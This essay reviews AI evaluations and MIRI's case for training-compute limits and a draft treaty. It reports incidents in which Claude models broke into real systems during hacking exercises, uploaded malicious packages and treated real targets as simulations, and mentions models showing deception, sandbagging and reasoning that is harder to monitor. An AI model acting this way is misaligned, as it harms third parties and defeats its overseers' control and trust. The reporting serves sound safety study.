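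By 1 September, OpenAI had stopped hedging and stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

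Defenders of evaluations can fairly call this a success. The tests gave a warning before release, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and better tests resolved the question in under four weeks. OpenAI also counted its uncertainty against the model, which puts the burden of proof where Barnett and Thiergart want it.

Critics draw a different conclusion from the episode. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, makes the same point about upper bounds as Barnett and Thiergart. A perfect score also shows more about the test's limits than the model's. Astra was already running inside OpenAI when the company realised how capable it might be, so the warning came too late for anyone worried about the model's behaviour before release. But the episode doesn't show whether a reassuring score can be trusted, because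 Astra's scores were never reassuring.

### Who checks the reasoning

In the same 2025 talk, Painter worried that companies would publish long reports of test results that no outsiders would read closely. A report can describe exploratory testing in a way that leaves readers thinking the company has established a limit. He wanted outside experts to check whether the tests were good stand-ins for the danger and whether the results supported the company's conclusion.

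METR has since done this kind of work with unusual access, but ran into a different problem. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR disclosed the removal, described the gaps as well as it could, and noted that much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations.

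OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the public is relying on METR's judgment in both cases. That is better than relying on the developer's, but it falls well short of the published justifications that Barnett and Thiergart asked for.

### When a model takes the real world for a test

A common worry is that a model will recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Anthropic's models have also made the opposite mistake.

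In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve hidden text from a target machine. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a contractor's environment had been left connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and attacked it anyway.

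Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted this in July but had changed its view by September. Researchers reran the model from points within the incident with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

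Anthropic had seen and reported milder forms of the behaviour, but its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no legitimate solution. The assumption that threat modelling is complete failed here in practice. The case also suggests that tests of behaviour, like tests of ability, establish only a minimum, since the real level of recklessness was higher than the tests had found.

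A choice Anthropic made while training Mythos 5 shows how little such tests can settle. It had two versions of the model, one with some extra training in respecting boundaries. Anthropic released the version without it, which staff found more usable. That version had scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. The company now thinks leaving out the extra training was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

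Anthropic then built tests that imitate the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. OpenAI's results for Astra are also hard to interpret. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. This is a real difference between two models under the same conditions, but it doesn't show how Astra would behave elsewhere.

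Anthropic's account also offers some defence of testing. The exercises ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, and it found that its filters for hacking requests would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It blames the lack of isolation for the harm and thinks current training methods can probably correct these particular faults. But faulty isolation does not explain everything. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in the separate AISI incident of the same summer, the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

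### Looking inside the model

Barnett and Thiergart limited their claim to behavioural tests, so the obvious way around it is to use tools that read a model's internal activity. These tools can also help when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers have altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to counteract this awareness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses that work as its opening example.

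Such tools are increasingly needed because models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. METR's reassurance about GPT-5 depended partly on reading such reasoning, so the same method would offer less reassurance about these newer models.

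Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic has therefore shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to working on tools that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that the decline in readable reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity directly.

Methods of this kind have given mixed results. In the sandbagging game, detectors trained on the models' internal activity correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms, and the blue team found the results hard to trust. Taylor and colleagues had too few models to estimate a miss rate for any of their methods, including these detectors. Anthropic's study of the Mythos 5 incident found only weak internal evidence that the model's statements differed from what was going on inside it.

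## MIRI's case for limiting training compute instead

In their April 2025 essay *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer compared the published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the way older dangerous industries manage risk. The essay is part of a MIRI series whose authors speak for themselves and not for the whole organisation. None of the five companies stated how much remaining risk it would accept or described a way to estimate that risk.

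Several of the policies also treated a model's measured ability as its actual ability, which turns a lower bound into an upper bound. Collman and colleagues showed this by adding words that the companies had left out. Where Anthropic had written that its level 2 safeguards were appropriate for all its current models, they inserted "we believe". Where Google DeepMind had described safeguards for models that pose a risk of severe harm, they changed this to models that "we assess to" pose one. They found that none of the five companies adequately allowed for false negatives.

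Collman and colleagues wanted each company to publish a probability of catastrophe, including an allowance for dangers nobody has thought of, as NASA does for mission failure. This is hard to do. In September 2024, commenting on draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, MIRI (2024) had suggested limits such as a one-in-a-thousand chance that a release kills more than a thousand people, but added that there was no good method for telling whether a model had crossed such a limit. Collman and colleagues expect critics to attack any number a company gives, and say that this criticism is the main reason to publish one.

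### From test results to limits set in advance

MIRI's proposals in 2024 still relied heavily on tests. In May, MIRI (2024) commented on a framework from Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues, asking for mandatory evaluations of what models might do on their own, both during development and before release. In its September comment, MIRI asked for firm red lines tied to specific tests, and for independently assessed safety cases where the risks were most severe. In October, MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) supported a US proposal to require companies to report on advanced models and large computing clusters.

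The Romney framework applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps usually counted to measure training compute. MIRI hoped regulators would eventually replace this threshold with ones based on what models can do. But it noted that nobody can know what a model can do until after it is trained, and this became the main reason for its later policy.

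By May 2025 the team wanted governments to be able to stop AI development altogether. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, called for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. They listed evaluations as one way to decide when to use it, but warned that the decision must be forward-looking, because "if the Off Switch is pressed too late, humanity loses".

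Six months later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts training runs according to how much compute they use.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
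| Post-training, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any permitted run above 10²² FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Any run below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |

Post-training here means any training after a model's initial large run, and all further training of models that existed before the agreement. People could keep using those older models. For a run that needs approval, the developer would hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing before it started. They would also check that it used only methods on an approved list.

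The ban starts low enough to cover DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its day, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. A training run at the limit cost around a million dollars in 2025, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

That post repeats the point from 2024 and adds that by the time a developer discovers what a model can do, the model may be impossible to contain. A developer can accurately estimate a training run's compute before starting, so nobody should exceed the limit by accident. Outsiders can also check the compute, because large runs need thousands of specialised chips. The draft would require every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two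 years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

A compute limit also works against a model that would deliberately fail tests, because the model is never trained. But someone still has to choose the limit, and the team did so by looking at existing models. It believed that the leading models of 2025, which were trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Barnett and Thiergart distrust this kind of inference from the absence of observed danger. The inference is better supported here than one drawn from a single low test score, because millions of people had used those models and the limit is far below the compute used to train them. MIRI still calls the choice a gamble and says that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence.

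### How fast the limit wears out

The margin shrinks as developers learn to get more out of the same compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability had been falling about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published on the team's blog in December 2025, gave a much higher estimate for recent models. It traced how the smallest training run that reached each of a series of scores on a general index of AI ability had changed over time. One way of averaging the results gave a 60-fold fall each year, and another gave 16-fold. The author forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

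| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10²⁴ run is worth after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 16-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 20-fold | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 60-fold | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

The team imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after publication, and one year has now passed. At the slowest rate in the table, a training run at the limit would still produce a model weaker than the best of 2025. At the faster rates, the ban could permit models at least as good as those unless negotiators lowered the limit.

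The higher figures measure catch-up progress, the rate at which smaller runs match a level that some larger run has already reached, so they can't show that a small run would match a giant one that nobody has done. Smaller models also catch up partly by training on the output of larger ones, a technique called distillation. A ban would mean no new large models to learn from, though the old ones would remain.

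The estimate is also unstable. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter noted that the detailed results ranged from about 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year and attributed the high average to two inefficient models. The commenter withdrew that objection after the author removed both models and got 44-fold and 16-fold, but still thought the method exaggerated, partly because newer models do more of their computation after training. The commenter agreed, however, that threefold was too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly fall at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, and says that changing the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates nearly tenfold.

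Scher and colleagues' main answer is to restrict research as well. Their draft would ban or monitor work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. They call these restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling threefold a year, the clusters that inspectors must watch shrink at the same rate, until ordinary home computers are enough to train one. A single discovery can also cut the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was by itself worth about two years of progress.

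They think governments could enforce this because few people can do the work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and governments could interview these people and track their employment. They admit that a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware, working on an unfamiliar approach to AI, would be much harder to find. Epoch AI suggests that most of the gains may come from better data, not better algorithms, which would make enforcement harder still. The draft's list of training methods includes preparing and generating data, but developers of permitted AI, such as medical systems, prepare data too.

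The head of the treaty's technical body could also tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. Keeping them tighter for longer would need the approval of an executive council that starts with two members, the United States and China. Either country could let the old limits return by withholding approval, even if the evidence was worrying.

### Buying ability after training

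A model can also improve without further training through inference scaling, which means using more computation on each answer, for example by reasoning at greater length. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argued that rapid inference scaling in released products would "derail" the use of training compute thresholds.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested that claim in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written as a fellow of MIRI's team, though the August post does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views. On several benchmarks, longer reasoning helped less and less and eventually stopped helping. Models with more training did better at any given reasoning length. To get 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed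 1.6 million. According to the post, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 25 times as much. But the token counts it quotes differ by a factor of only 14, so the substitution may take less extra inference than the post suggests.

On this evidence, a developer under the limit could make up for perhaps a tenfold shortage of training compute, but not an unlimited one. The data are sparse and skewed towards science and mathematics, and they don't cover sampling many answers and keeping the best.

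Ruiloba Portilla found it harder to dismiss the possibility that a developer could have a model reason at length to produce excellent training material, train a better model of similar size on it, and repeat. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year, so such material is getting much cheaper to make. It is unclear from public data whether companies are doing this. The draft treaty's definition of a training run covers a model that learns by playing against itself, but does not mention the computation used to write training data.

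A related problem is that the draft restricts training but leaves people free to run existing models. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much. By October 2026, METR was examining how far AI had sped up research inside Anthropic. A treaty signed now would leave much stronger models in use than one signed in August 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can do much of the research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which is more intrusive.

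### A filter or a ban

Many critics of compute thresholds would keep them in a smaller role. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the view emerging from recent research is that training compute is useful as a first screen but isn't a sufficient basis for regulation, and that rules must also cover how models run after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Sara Hooker's criticism that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It adds that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original run. Fine-tuning a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore usually take less than 10²³ FLOP. The draft's ban on post-training would not cover such a run, though the run would still need approval if it used more than 10²² FLOP.

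*The Inference Gap* warns that a developer could combine a training run below a regulatory threshold with heavy inference and get the abilities of a leading model without the extra duties. This weakens a ban as much as a filter, because both depend on small runs being safe. Above the threshold, a filter lets the developer train the large model, test it, and possibly continue if the results look reassuring, so a falsely low score is still a danger. A ban avoids that danger by ruling out all large models, including safe and useful ones.

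### Costs and cheating

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would sacrifice benefits from better AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also concede that it would give governments powers they could abuse. They answer that the present course could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence, which would be far worse. That comparison is persuasive only if companies are likely to build one. Scher and colleagues also argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the plan's drawbacks, and that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

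They also admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. If a country broke the rules and sanctions failed, the draft would permit sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. The plan therefore reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe partly by accepting some risk of war.

Cheating is the main practical difficulty. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. At the speed the draft assigns to that chip, 10,000 of them running at full capacity would complete a 10²⁴ run in about 28 hours and a run 100 times larger in under four months. Finding smaller sites would depend on domestic authorities, sales records and whistleblowers, and a cheating government would provide little of this help. MIRI says that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. So a government could easily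 break the limit by hiding a modest data centre. A run far above the limit would take months or a much larger site, which gives others a better chance of noticing.

### The tests MIRI would keep

The draft treaty uses evaluations in several ways. It allows exceptions to the limits for activities such as safety evaluations, and these exceptions could include supervised training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body could pause an approved run if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour. It could also test the finished models to see whether the limits on compute, chips and research needed changing. It would watch for new prompting methods that make an old model more capable.

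A bad evaluation result could therefore stop a training run below the limit, but a good result alone would not allow a developer to exceed it. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt include a field of alignment research with years of success and wide agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, neither of which any current test could establish.

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on the team's blog that gives only its author's views, also welcomes a bill built around evaluations, calling it "a great first step". The bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers disclose their most advanced systems, including data and weights, to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. The author likes its focus on loss of control and its requirement that Congress receive a plan for permanent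 oversight within 360 days. But the author objects that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally, even though a superintelligence would already be a threat at those stages.

### Whether test results stop companies

Collman and colleagues noticed that by the spring of 2025 Anthropic had deleted from its policy a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in November when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

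OpenAI, by contrast, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Weeks before, OpenAI had restricted internal work on an earlier Astra model over its hacking ability. Tests can change what a company does, even at a commercial cost. But OpenAI chose the standard and judged the result itself, and by mid-November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

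Neither case settles whether compute makes a better trigger than a test. Anthropic could have dropped a voluntary limit on compute just as easily, and a law could require companies to stop after a bad test result. How firmly a rule binds depends mostly on who can change it. MIRI's treaty would give that power to governments instead of companies. Governments could also withdraw, but only after giving a year's notice and giving up their large chip clusters.

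As of December 2026, AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require much less than either approach, and none of them caps training compute. California makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will also require frameworks from January 2027, along with incident reports within 72 hours, and will fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but a developer that meets those duties may train a model of any size.
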